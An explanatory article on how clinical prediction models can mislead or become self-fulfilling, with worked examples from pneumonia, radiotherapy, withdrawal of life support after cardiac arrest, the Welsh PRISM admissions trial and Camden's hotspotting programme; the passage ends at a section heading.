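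Researchers disagree about what these difficulties mean for ordinary models. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that any non-causal model may be futile or harmful. They argue that such models are meant to estimate a person's risk, not the effect of changing something. They are right that risk under current care is useful for planning and for telling patients what to expect, but the pneumonia researchers wanted to use the risk to change the care. Ordinary models are still the norm in at least some fields. The October 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* reported that most available models in that field estimate prognosis under the care patients received.

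### Do readable models solve the problem?

The pneumonia case is often used to argue for interpretable models, whose workings people can read. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because they could read it, and the later model revealed similar patterns that the team had missed for two decades. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the old neural network had probably learned them too. Readability did not reduce accuracy in the 2015 comparison, where the additive models had the highest AUROCs.

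Developers who find that the asthma term is wrong still need to work out the correct value. Caruana and his co-authors suggest deleting the term, or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, deleting it would give asthma patients roughly the average risk of 10%, when their risk without intensive care is 25%. An expert could raise the figure, but would need a source other than the model for the size of the increase. If developers instead removed asthma from the data and retrained the model, it might reproduce part of the same pattern through related features such as wheezing.

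Readers are also more likely to question a pattern that contradicts what they know, such as the asthma rule, than a distortion in the direction they expect. In the 2015 model, risk jumped at about age 86. The paper suggested that doctors might treat the very old differently and so increase their risk of death, though the jump could also be a statistical accident. A doctor who expects older patients to do worse might accept the graph without asking how those patients were treated.

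A readable model can even encourage the wrong conclusion. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) describe a study of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million UK adults, in which the model showed a lower risk for current smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so the smoking coefficient left out some of the harm. The study's researchers warned against reading the coefficient as cause and effect, but policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its policies to shield vulnerable people.

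Developers can combine readability with prediction under intervention, but they have to do the causal inference separately. *Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma* (2025) describes decision trees that recommend treatments for injured spleens. Because the records contained each patient's outcome only under the treatment they received, the researchers had to estimate the outcomes under the alternatives before building the trees. They did this with one model of outcomes and another of how doctors chose treatments.

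## Predicted death and the withdrawal of treatment

The pneumonia team noticed the asthma rule before any hospital had acted on it. When doctors act on a misleading forecast of death, the deaths that follow can make the forecast look right. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling because it changes care in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the conditions under which this can happen in a simple setting. Intensive care researchers have tried for more than twenty years to measure how often it happens to patients with brain injuries.

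### A harmful policy that raises the AUROC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival at six months from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital ends up treating patients who gain nothing from it and withholding it from those who would have benefited.

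The following figures, for 1,000 patients, are invented.

| Alive at six months | Slow-growing tumour (500 patients) | Fast-growing tumour (500 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Without radiotherapy | 70% | 30% |

Before the model is introduced, every patient gets radiotherapy, and 350 + 250 = 600 survive. Patients with slow-growing tumours make up 350 of the 600 survivors (58.3%) and 150 of the 400 who die (37.5%). The model makes only two different forecasts, so its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.583 − 0.375)/2, or 0.60.

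After the change, only patients with slow-growing tumours get radiotherapy, and 500 patients survive, 350 with slow-growing tumours and 150 with fast-growing ones. Patients with slow-growing tumours now make up 70% of the survivors and 30% of the deaths, so the AUROC is 0.5 + (0.70 − 0.30)/2 = 0.70.

The new treatment policy has caused 100 more deaths within six months, and the model appears to work better than before. If the hospital had done the opposite and treated only the fast-growing tumours, 600 patients would still have survived, half as many people would have had radiotherapy, and the AUROC would have stayed at 0.60.

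The example is hypothetical, but doctors do treat some patients with a poor forecast less aggressively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use partly to avoid overtreating patients they expect to die soon anyway. Less treatment may well be right for many of these patients, but we can't tell from the score's accuracy, because the answer depends on how much they would gain from treatment.

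### What a change in AUROC means

In this simple setting, only one group's care changes when the hospital starts using the model. The AUROC rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens and falls if the gap narrows. A wider gap could mean that patients with a good forecast are doing better, or that patients with a bad forecast are doing worse. The hospital can tell which only if it knows whose care changed.

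| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | Whose care changed | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Bad forecast: lost treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Good forecast: gained treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Good forecast: lost treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Nobody | Bad forecast: gained treatment | Harm | Benefit |

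The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row describes the more familiar practice of starting to treat people at high risk. In that case, a falling AUROC is a good sign, because treatment has brought high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, although the fall can look like a failure of the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define "self-fulfilling" more narrowly and technically than usual, as describing a model whose AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that this always happens when a treatment helps some patients, harms none and goes only to those with a good forecast. The result holds both when the hospital withdraws the treatment from the other patients, which can only hurt them, and when nobody had the treatment before, in which case the policy can only help. A stable or rising AUROC therefore doesn't show whether the policy hurt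 or helped patients. High accuracy in earlier tests doesn't rule out harm either, because the proof doesn't depend on how well the model initially ranked patients.

The paper also reports simulations in which harm did not depend on unusual assumptions. Harmful models with a rising AUROC appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, including when the effect was similar in both groups, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

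### Why stable calibration can be a bad sign

The second main result concerns calibration. For each group of patients,

change in survival = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on survival.

Treatment raises the survival rate of patients with fast-growing tumours by 20 percentage points. The share of these patients who are treated falls from 100% to zero, so their survival rate falls by 20 points. The share of other patients who are treated doesn't change, so neither does their survival rate.

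If a model's forecasts matched outcomes before deployment, they can match them afterwards only if, for every group, either treatment stays the same or the treatment does not affect the outcome. Good calibration both before and after deployment is therefore an odd goal for a tool meant to improve treatment decisions, because a model that achieves it has not changed outcomes.

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show that the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 30% survive, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Staff might conclude that the model was too optimistic and refit it to the latest data, which is the standard remedy for calibration drift. The updated model would predict 30% survival for these patients, and the hospital would continue to refuse them radiotherapy. The model would then have an AUROC of 0.70 and perfect calibration,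 even though 100 of every 1,000 patients would die who would have lived under the original policy.

The proofs assume that the model uses a single feature with two possible values, that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few real hospitals fit this description, because doctors usually treated some patients and not others, and most models have many inputs. The table is therefore a poor guide to a change in AUROC at a real hospital, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for looking back at models that went into use without proper testing. The calibration theorem also concerns averages. If a treatment helps half the patients with a given score and harms the other half equally, stopping it leaves the group's survival unchanged but worsens the first half's chances and improves the second half's.

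The warning about AUROC holds despite these limits, because the claim is only that a model can harm patients while its AUROC rises, and one example is enough to prove that. According to the paper, US and European medicines regulators expect models to be monitored after release, but their guidance concentrates on predictive performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes. They think the best test is a randomised trial like the one the pneumonia researchers proposed, in which only some doctors get the model.

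### Withdrawing life support after a brain injury

In intensive care, a forecast of a poor outcome can lead directly to death. Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors expect severe brain damage, they and the family may agree to withdraw the ventilator and other life support. Most patients who stay unconscious in intensive care after a cardiac arrest die following such a decision, according to Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. Doctors usually base the forecast on examinations and scans, sometimes with the help of a score, but it can be self-fulfilling in the same way as a forecast from software.

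Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. The tests suggest severe brain damage, and his family and doctor decide to let him die. Mertens and colleagues accept that this can be highly reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because Hans dies either way.

The same problem affects statistics on whole groups of patients. Write w for the share of patients whose life support doctors withdraw, and d for the death rate among those who keep it. If everyone in the first group dies,

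observed death rate = w + (1 − w) × d.

When doctors withdraw life support from 95% of patients with a certain test result, the observed death rate is 100% if the result is always fatal, and 98% if only 60% of those kept on life support die. A hospital with a few dozen such patients couldn't tell the two cases apart, although in the second case many of the patients might have lived if life support had continued.

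In *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, Becker and colleagues (2001) found that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of outcome after bleeding inside the brain. Some patients in categories that doctors traditionally considered hopeless recovered reasonably well with aggressive treatment. Becker and colleagues concluded that withdrawing support from patients with a poor expected outcome biases the models that predict outcomes. The link between support and survival does not by itself prove that withdrawing support causes deaths, since doctors tend to give less support to patients who are already closest to death. The recoveries are stronger evidence because they show that patients in the supposedly hopeless categories did not always die.

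A later study by Morgenstern and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the bias. It followed patients at five hospitals who arrived with reduced consciousness after a brain haemorrhage and received full medical care for at least five days. The ICH Score is a simple scale that estimates the risk of death within 30 days of such a haemorrhage. UMEM's *Prognostication in intracerebral hemorrhage*, a teaching note for emergency doctors, reports that 20.2% of the patients died within 30 days, about 30 percentage points fewer than the score predicted.

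Patients with higher scores were still more likely to die, so the score ranked patients sensibly, but it greatly overestimated their risk. Its developers had presumably based it on patients whose care doctors often limited. Some of the gap between predicted and actual deaths must come from selection, though. Only 109 of 417 patients entered the study, and a doctor or relative had ruled out resuscitation for another 148 before the fifth day. Those 148 probably included many of the most severely injured.

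### Early withdrawal after cardiac arrest

A trial of resuscitation methods at 151 North American hospitals from 2007 to 2009 recorded when and why patients died. Among 4,265 patients who lived for at least an hour after reaching hospital, staff withdrew life support from 919 within about three days because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and all 919 died.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to these patients if life support had continued, so researchers compared them with similar patients. They estimated each patient's chance of early withdrawal from age, previous illnesses, heart rhythm and other details, then paired nearly all of the 919 with patients who had a similar chance but did not lose life support in those first days. Of these comparison patients, 25% left hospital alive and 16% did so with good function. If the same rates applied across the United States, early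 withdrawal would account for about 2,300 deaths a year, including nearly 1,500 people who might have recovered well.

Those national figures are rough. The trial had no detailed record of patients' neurological condition, which doctors mainly relied on when they withdrew treatment. If the patients who had life support withdrawn had worse brain injuries than their matches, 16% is too high. But some of the comparison patients had life support withdrawn later, which biases the estimate downward.

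May, Ruthazer and colleagues reached similar results in a separate analysis, *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (2019). They found a good outcome in 21% of matched patients and estimated that 19% of the patients who died after early withdrawal would also have had a good outcome. The agreement makes a calculation error somewhat less likely, but both analyses would be wrong in the same direction if doctors saw signs of severe injury that the data didn't include.

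### Countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support

A stronger comparison uses patients from places where doctors seldom withdraw life support. Lagebrant and colleagues studied 497 patients from two large international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest. They matched these patients with others from South Korea and a group of Italian hospitals, where withdrawal was rare or absent.

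This study also included the results of neurological tests. European guidelines from 2021 list several unfavourable signs, such as severe damage on a brain scan or no response in the brain when doctors stimulate a nerve in the arm. Two or more together count as evidence that a poor outcome is likely. The researchers matched patients exactly on the number of unfavourable signs, and on their estimated chance of withdrawal. The table gives the six-month outcomes for the Korean and Italian patients, who kept their life support. A good recovery means being independent in basic daily activities.

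| Matched patients who kept life support | Good recovery | Alive with a poor outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, two or more signs | 0 of 133 | 20 of 133 (15%) |
| Italy, two or more signs | 0 of 69 | 17 of 69 (25%) |
| South Korea, any number of signs | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 of 298 (14%) |
| Italy, any number of signs | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 of 166 (22%) |

Among patients with two or more signs, withdrawing treatment did not appear to prevent any good recoveries, but it did prevent survival with severe disability. The results were very different for patients with fewer than two signs. Doctors withdrew treatment from 497 patients in the trials, and only one of them made a good recovery.

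The paper's summary applies the recovery rates of 18% in South Korea and 26% in Italy to patients with an uncertain prognosis, meaning no more than one unfavourable sign, but both rates include patients with two or more. Those patients made up half of the matched Korean group and 43% of the Italian one, and none of them recovered. Without them, the recovery rate rises to 55 of 148 (37%) in South Korea and 43 of 94 (46%) in Italy. Some of the remaining patients had too few tests to show two signs, so the rate for patients with a truly uncertain prognosis could be even higher.

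That doesn't mean 40% of the uncertain patients in the trials would have recovered, because their doctors may have withdrawn treatment for reasons that the data don't include, such as other serious illness or the patient's known wishes. The Korean and Italian patients also came from ordinary registries rather than trials, and their care may have differed. Lagebrant and colleagues weighted the controls to resemble all the patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, and estimated that 17% to 18% of those patients, or about 85 to 88 people, would have had a good recovery.

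When the researchers matched all eligible patients, including those who never faced a decision about withdrawal, 31% to 32% made a good recovery in both kinds of place. This seems to count against the estimate, because the trials should have had a lower rate if withdrawal prevented many recoveries. But 88 lost recoveries among the trials' 2,768 eligible patients would lower the rate by only about three percentage points, and small differences in care between the countries could easily hide a gap of that size.

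### Experts' views of patients who died

Another approach is to ask specialists what they think would have happened. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 comatose patients treated at one US centre between 2010 and 2022, and classed 1,431 as having an uncertain outcome. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the study included them because doctors might have held back some treatments.

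Groups of three or four experts, from a panel of 38, reviewed each case using the original scans and brain recordings. Each expert estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 36% of cases, everyone in the group put it below 1%. In 16%, everyone put it at 1% or more, and in the other 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

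The paper's main finding is that 64% of the patients had some potential for recovery, which means only that at least one expert put their chance at 1% or higher. In 86% of cases, all the experts put the chance below 10%, and they agreed on 10% or more for only 18 patients. The experts' disagreement is more troubling than the 64% figure, because it suggests that the prognosis a family receives may depend on which doctor is on duty.

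It is hard to know how far to trust the estimates. When the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, the experts recognised their good prospects. Nobody could run the same test on the patients who died. The experts had also gained their experience in a field where deaths after withdrawal seem to confirm the original prognosis, so they may share the pessimism that the study was meant to detect.

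The timing of withdrawal is also concerning, because doctors withdrew life support from many patients at a stage when some other patients who later recovered were still unconscious. Half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons at this centre happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Half of the patients with a good outcome had woken by 47 hours, but a quarter took more than 91 hours.

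### Models trained on these deaths

In *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2023) warn that machine learning increases the potential for past records to guide care systematically, and so to create self-fulfilling predictions. A model that has learned a doctor's excessive pessimism from those records can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, rather than only that doctor's own patients.

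Model developers have to decide how to handle data from patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, and neither simple option works. Consider 100 patients with the same recorded features, 20 of whom would recover if all 100 stayed on life support. Doctors withdraw it from 70 patients, including 8 of the 20. The other 12 recover.

- If developers count every death after withdrawal as a poor outcome, the recovery rate is 12 out of 100, or 12%.
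- If they leave out the 70 patients, it is 12 out of 30, or 40%.

The correct figure is 20%. The first method assumes the doctors were always right, and the second assumes they chose patients at random. The range of possibilities can be wide. At Elmer and colleagues' centre, 26% of patients had a good outcome, but the figure could be as high as 86% if everyone with an uncertain outcome might also have had a good one.

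If a hospital used the 12% model and withdrew life support from everyone with less than a 15% predicted chance of recovery, the next 100 such patients would all die. A model retrained on their records would predict no chance of recovery, and it would be perfectly calibrated because later patients like them would also have life support withdrawn and die.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 article, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In this example, the estimate would then be between 12% and 40%, depending on the weight, and the records don't show which weight is right. The article also suggests looking for patients who continued treatment despite a poor forecast. This is more promising because their outcomes show what happens when treatment continues, but these patients are unlikely to be typical. Their families may have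 insisted on treatment because they saw signs of improvement.

Researchers are also trying to correct the models. Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) compared several methods of predicting outcomes when withdrawal may have biased the data, in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*. Expert reviews could also supply some of the outcomes that are unknown because treatment was withdrawn. In the 2025 study, however, 38 experts needed more than 1,000 hours to review one centre's patients, and they often disagreed.

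King and Mertens attribute the problem partly to a lack of accountability. They argue that self-fulfilling predictions become feedback loops when nobody is accountable for them and so nobody corrects them. In the example, the hospital could break the loop by continuing treatment for some patients below the 15% line, but its performance reports would give it no reason to.

### When a forecast of death is right

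Many forecasts of death or severe disability are correct, and acting on them can spare patients weeks of invasive treatment with no prospect of recovery. The strongest evidence comes from patients with two or more unfavourable signs. The Korean and Italian groups included 413 such patients, counting those the researchers couldn't match, and none made a good recovery.

A policy of waiting longer has produced similar evidence.

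At the hospital described in *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, doctors usually observe patients for at least seven days and combine several tests before they consider withdrawing treatment. Some patients stayed on life support despite poor test results and left hospital still unconscious. The researchers followed them long term and found no unexpected late recoveries.

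Neither result proves that recovery is impossible. When none of 413 patients recovers, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, the upper 95% confidence limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 such patients with no recoveries. Elmer and colleagues add that doctors who never withdraw life support may still treat patients less intensively if they think the case is hopeless, so the problem may also affect the Korean and Italian results to some extent.

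Whether to withdraw treatment depends on the patient's wishes as well as the accuracy of the forecast. Among all the matched Korean patients, 18% made a good recovery and 14% survived with a poor outcome, while the rest died despite continued support. People differ on whether they would accept those odds. Elmer and colleagues note that relatives can ethically decide to stop treatment even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have wanted to live with severe disability. A forecast can inform that decision or prompt a conversation about the patient's wishes, but the family needs to know how uncertain the forecast is.

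### Safeguards in current practice

According to Lagebrant and colleagues, the 2021 European guidelines include three safeguards against premature decisions. Doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the cardiac arrest before making a neurological prognosis, and they should look for at least two unfavourable signs. If the prognosis is still uncertain, they should keep observing and reassess the patient.

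The protocol for TEMP-CARE, a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, applies these rules strictly. According to *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an expected poor outcome does not justify withdrawing life support before the formal assessment at 72 hours. Life support can be withdrawn earlier for other reasons, such as irreversible failure of several organs or a newly discovered advance directive. The physician who makes the prognosis doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

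For severe brain injuries more generally, the Neurocritical Care Society also recommends waiting at least 72 hours, according to the 2026 review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*. The review cites a study in which 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the standard coma scale had a favourable outcome six months later. It also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation.

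Hospitals don't always follow such rules. Only 61% of the withdrawals that Lagebrant and colleagues studied met the standard of two signs, although the trials had their own criteria and began before the 2021 guidelines. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an uncertain prognosis. Waiting is also less useful if doctors don't do the tests. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most US patients die before doctors can make a reliable prognosis, and without the assessments that guidelines recommend.

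### Data that could separate correct from self-fulfilling forecasts

When a forecast of death is used to decide whether to withdraw treatment, it is correct if the patient would have died even with full treatment. Testing it therefore requires outcomes from similar patients who stayed on life support.

Some of the necessary data already exist in countries where withdrawal is rare, and in hospitals where some families refuse it. To use them, researchers need to know which test results each patient had, when doctors made the prognosis, and whether and why they withdrew treatment. If a registry records only the date of death, researchers can't tell whether a patient died despite full support or because doctors withdrew it.

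Researchers studying a new test or model can also keep its results from the treating doctors until the outcome is known, so that the results can't influence the decision to withdraw treatment. Some bias remains, because the doctors will still act on older tests that often agree with the new one.

Randomly choosing which patients lose life support would be unethical, but researchers can randomise how hospitals make their forecasts. *Improving Appropriate Neurologic Prognostication after Cardiac Arrest* (Scales, Golan and colleagues, 2016) tested a programme for improving prognosis in a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals switch to a new practice one after another in random order. If recoveries increase when hospitals wait longer and test more thoroughly, some of the earlier forecasts must have been self-fulfilling, whereas an increase only in severely disabled survivors would mean the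 earlier forecasts were probably right about most patients.

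## Predicting emergency admissions in Wales

Doctors may offer less treatment to a patient they expect to die, but preventive programmes offer extra care to the people at greatest risk. The Welsh Government commissioned a risk score called PRISM so that general practices could find patients likely to need an emergency admission and help them before it happened. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) reported in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* that admissions, time in hospital and costs all rose in a randomised trial of the score.

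The plan had looked sensible because about half of England's emergency admissions came from 5% of the population, and an estimated one in five was avoidable. England had 5.3 million emergency admissions in 2012–13, which cost about £12.5 billion.

### How practices used the score

PRISM estimates a person's chance of an emergency admission in the next 12 months. It uses 37 variables from hospital and GP records and a measure of local deprivation. In the trial its AUROC was 0.749, about as good as similar tools. But it underestimated risk for high-risk patients and overestimated it for the lowest-risk ones.

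The software sorts each practice's patients into four groups: the 80% at lowest risk, the next 15%, the next 4.5% and the top 0.5%. The trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model* (Hutchings, Evans and colleagues, 2013), matched each group with a different kind of care. The top group would get individual case management, and the groups below it would get disease management, support in looking after themselves, and prevention.

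Practices instead focused on the highest-risk group because of a financial incentive. The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays GPs for meeting set targets, had begun to reward Welsh practices for identifying and reviewing the 0.5% of patients at significant risk of an emergency admission.

The researchers invited all 77 practices in one health board in south Wales, and 32 volunteered. They grouped these into 11 clusters for a stepped-wedge trial. Practices received the software, a handbook, two hours of training, a help desk and advice from two local GPs, but were not told what care to give. The researchers followed 230,099 patients through anonymised NHS records from February 2013 to September 2014.

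Staff logged in only 260 times, about eight times per practice. Most practices printed lists of patients, mainly for the payment scheme. The trial's full report, *Predictive risk stratification model* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018), adds that use declined after the scheme's reporting period ended.

### Did admissions rise?

| Per person per year | Without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted difference | Published increase |
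|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.005 | 1% |
| Emergency department attendances | 0.36 | 0.36 | +0.006 | 3% |
| Days in hospital | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.010 | 3% |
| Outpatient visits | 1.70 | 1.72 | +0.035 | 5% |
| NHS cost | £1,535 | £1,548 | +£76 | not given |

In the row for days in hospital, the average fell but the published result is an increase of 3%, because the published percentages come from an analysis of ln(1 + y), where y is a person's yearly number of events. Researchers often use logarithms when a few people have very large numbers, but the results then no longer describe the average. Suppose one patient has eight admissions in a year and another has none, and the next year they have five and one. Total admissions fall from eight to six, but the average of ln(1 + y) rises from 1.10 to 1.24.

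The logarithmic result therefore suggests that hospital use spread to more people, and according to the full report, the proportion of people with an emergency admission increased. This result doesn't show that the NHS handled many more admissions. The adjusted increase in the average was 5 admissions per 1,000 people per year, or about 3%, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. Judging by the published standard deviations, its standard error is about 6 per 1,000, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

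The increase in cost has a confidence interval of £46 to £106 and comes from an analysis in ordinary pounds, so it is more reliable. But the unadjusted difference between the two phases was only £13. In a stepped-wedge trial the new practice always comes later than the old one, so researchers must adjust for season and for trends over time. The adjustment implies that, without PRISM, costs would have fallen by about £60 per person. The software itself cost 11p per patient in its first year.

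The trial is good evidence that PRISM did not do what the Welsh Government wanted. By the same rough calculation, PRISM is unlikely to have reduced admissions by more than about 5%. The evidence that it caused harm is weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. Deaths were similar in the two phases, at 9.58 per 1,000 patients a year without PRISM and 9.25 with it. With PRISM, patients were slightly less satisfied but had better physical health scores. The health scores are hard to trust, though, because the patients at highest risk of admission reported better physical health than those at lowest risk.

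### Why admissions might have risen

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the lists alerted GPs to needs they had missed and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. If so, some of the extra admissions may have benefited patients. An emergency admission is only a proxy for a preventable crisis, and a person with untreated heart failure may need a hospital bed. The trial can't test this explanation because the researchers did not compare how ill patients were on admission before and after GPs got PRISM.

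GPs may also have had nowhere else to send patients. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams, but this didn't happen. In a survey at the end of the trial, 15 of 25 practice staff said that a lack of resources to meet the needs they identified had affected their use of PRISM. NIHR's *Introducing a primary care risk prediction tool did not reduce emergency admissions*, a commentary from the trial's funder, also raises the question of whether existing services limited how far practices could manage complex illness outside hospital. This explanation is plausible, but the trial couldn't test it because no practice received the extra access.

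Alternatively, practices may have concentrated on the 0.5% of patients at highest risk and paid less attention to everyone else. The costs seem to support this. Multiplying each risk group's extra cost by its size shows that about 60% of the increase came from the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom practices had little reason to look up in PRISM. Average admissions also rose in the two lower-risk groups and fell slightly in the two higher-risk ones. On the logarithmic scale, however, the increase was largest in the top group, which fits the idea that GPs became more willing to admit the patients on their lists.

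The payment scheme might have had these effects without PRISM. Practices in the trial did not have to start the scheme's reviews until they had the software, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Staff also used PRISM so little that it is unlikely to have changed the care of 230,000 people very much.

Wales abandoned its national roll-out of a tool for predicting emergency admissions. According to Swansea University's *Avoiding unintended consequences of healthcare interventions*, 14% of Welsh practices had access to such a tool in 2020, compared with more than 80% across the UK. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, estimate that abandoning the roll-out saved £220 million a year, largely through avoided days in hospital. This is surprising because average days in hospital did not rise in the trial.

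Without this kind of evidence, England committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to a scheme in which general practices kept registers of high-risk patients. More than 95% of practices joined, but a planned national evaluation never took place. Kingston and colleagues plan to compare emergency admissions before and after about 205 areas of England approved prediction tools. For some of those areas, they also plan to examine how ill the admitted patients were, which should show whether GPs lowered their threshold for sending patients to hospital.

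### High risk and small benefit

Even with a perfect forecast of admissions, practices would not have known which patients they could keep out of hospital. In an example with invented figures, a programme has 100 places and can give them all to group A or all to group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions without the programme | 40 | 15 |
| Share that the programme prevents | one-twentieth | two-fifths |
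| Admissions prevented | 2 | 6 |
| Emergency admissions with the programme | 38 | 9 |

A risk score gives every place to group A and prevents two admissions, when the same places could have prevented six. The number prevented is

places × risk × share of admissions prevented,

and PRISM estimates only the risk. Group A would be the better choice if the programme prevented more than 15% of its admissions. Ranking by risk goes wrong when the share prevented drops steeply as risk rises.

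GPs in the trial concentrated on the highest-risk patients, but told the researchers that these patients were the least suitable for preventive care and that PRISM might be more useful for lower-risk groups. For example, a patient with advanced lung disease may already see a specialist nurse every week and still need hospital care each winter. Someone with poorly controlled diabetes and no regular follow-up could gain much more from one appointment.

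The top group was also too small to change total emergency admissions much. Its members had about 3.5 emergency admissions each per year before PRISM, but they made up only 0.5% of patients and about 11% of all admissions. If practices had prevented a fifth of the group's admissions, the total would have fallen by about 2%. Geraint Lewis, NHS England's chief data officer, had warned in 2013 that a meaningful reduction would require cheaper, less intensive help for people at moderately high risk.

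### Regression to the mean in Camden

Programmes for high-risk patients often look successful until a randomised trial tests them. This is usually because of regression to the mean. People selected because of a recent extreme event tend to be closer to average afterwards, whether or not anyone intervenes.

In a hypothetical town, 100 people have a 50% chance of going into hospital in any six months, and another 900 have a 5% chance. In a typical half-year, 50 of the first group and 45 of the second go into hospital. A programme then enrols all 95 and does nothing for them. Over the next six months, about 25 of the 50 and 2 of the 45 go into hospital. Admissions among those enrolled have dropped from 95 to about 27, and the programme would look effective in a before-after study.

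Something similar happened in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers ran a programme for people with frequent hospital stays, several chronic illnesses and problems such as homelessness or drug use. After a 2011 *New Yorker* article by the surgeon Atul Gawande made the programme famous, federal money helped spread versions of it to other cities. The evidence for the Camden programme was a comparison of spending on 36 patients before and after it.

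Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues then randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care (*Health Care Hotspotting*, 2020). All had had at least one other hospital stay in the previous six months. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited the programme's patients at home an average of 7.6 times, went with them to medical appointments, and helped with medicines and benefits. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the control group had returned to hospital. The adjusted difference was 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.0 to 7.6).

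Among the programme's patients, the chance of an admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. The control group had a similar drop. The result for the programme's patients also depended on the earlier period used for comparison. Their chance of an admission in the six months after enrolment was 29 points higher than in the period 12 to 18 months before it.

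The Camden Coalition chose patients based on their recent admissions, not with a prognostic model. A good model partly allows for regression to the mean because its developers fit it to later outcomes. In the imaginary town, it would forecast about 27 admissions among the 95 people. But a before-after study of patients with high scores can still mislead, because scores like PRISM rely heavily on recent use of care.

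Regression to the mean could also explain the pattern across PRISM's risk groups more simply. The researchers grouped patients by their score at the start. By the later period with PRISM, some patients who began with low scores would have become ill and some with high scores would have recovered. Average admissions would then rise in the lower groups and fall in the higher ones, as they did. The adjustment for trends should have removed some of this effect, but the pattern is still weak evidence that GPs neglected low-risk patients.

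The Camden result has limits. The trial could not rule out a reduction in readmissions of up to 6 percentage points, and only 28% of patients got both a home visit within five days and a medical appointment within seven, as the programme intended. Many had no stable home or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. A later analysis, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days. Three of its five authors worked for the Camden Coalition. More importantly, researchers cannot randomise how fully a patient takes part, and a patient with a home and a phone may find it easier both to meet a nurse and to stay out of hospital.

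Finkelstein and colleagues point out that earlier randomised trials of support after discharge had cut readmissions by 15% to 45% among Medicare patients. Most of those programmes served people who had used hospitals about half as much as Camden's patients. The groups also differed in age, social problems and other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, it is what we would expect if the heaviest users of hospitals are often the hardest to help.

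### Choosing patients by estimated benefit

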